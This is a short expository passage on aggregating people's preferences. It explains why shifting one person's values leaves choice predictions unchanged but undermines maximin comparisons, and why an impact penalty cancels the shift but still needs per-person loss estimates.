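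Shirali and colleagues raise another problem for stricter rules. Adding 5 to all of Ana's values doesn't change any prediction about her choices, but it can change who counts as worst off, so comparisons alone can't support maximin over people's values. An impact penalty avoids this problem because the extra 5 is in both the baseline and the outcome, so it cancels when the code subtracts one from the other. But the code still needs a separate estimate of each person's loss, which a model trained on anonymous answers can't provide.
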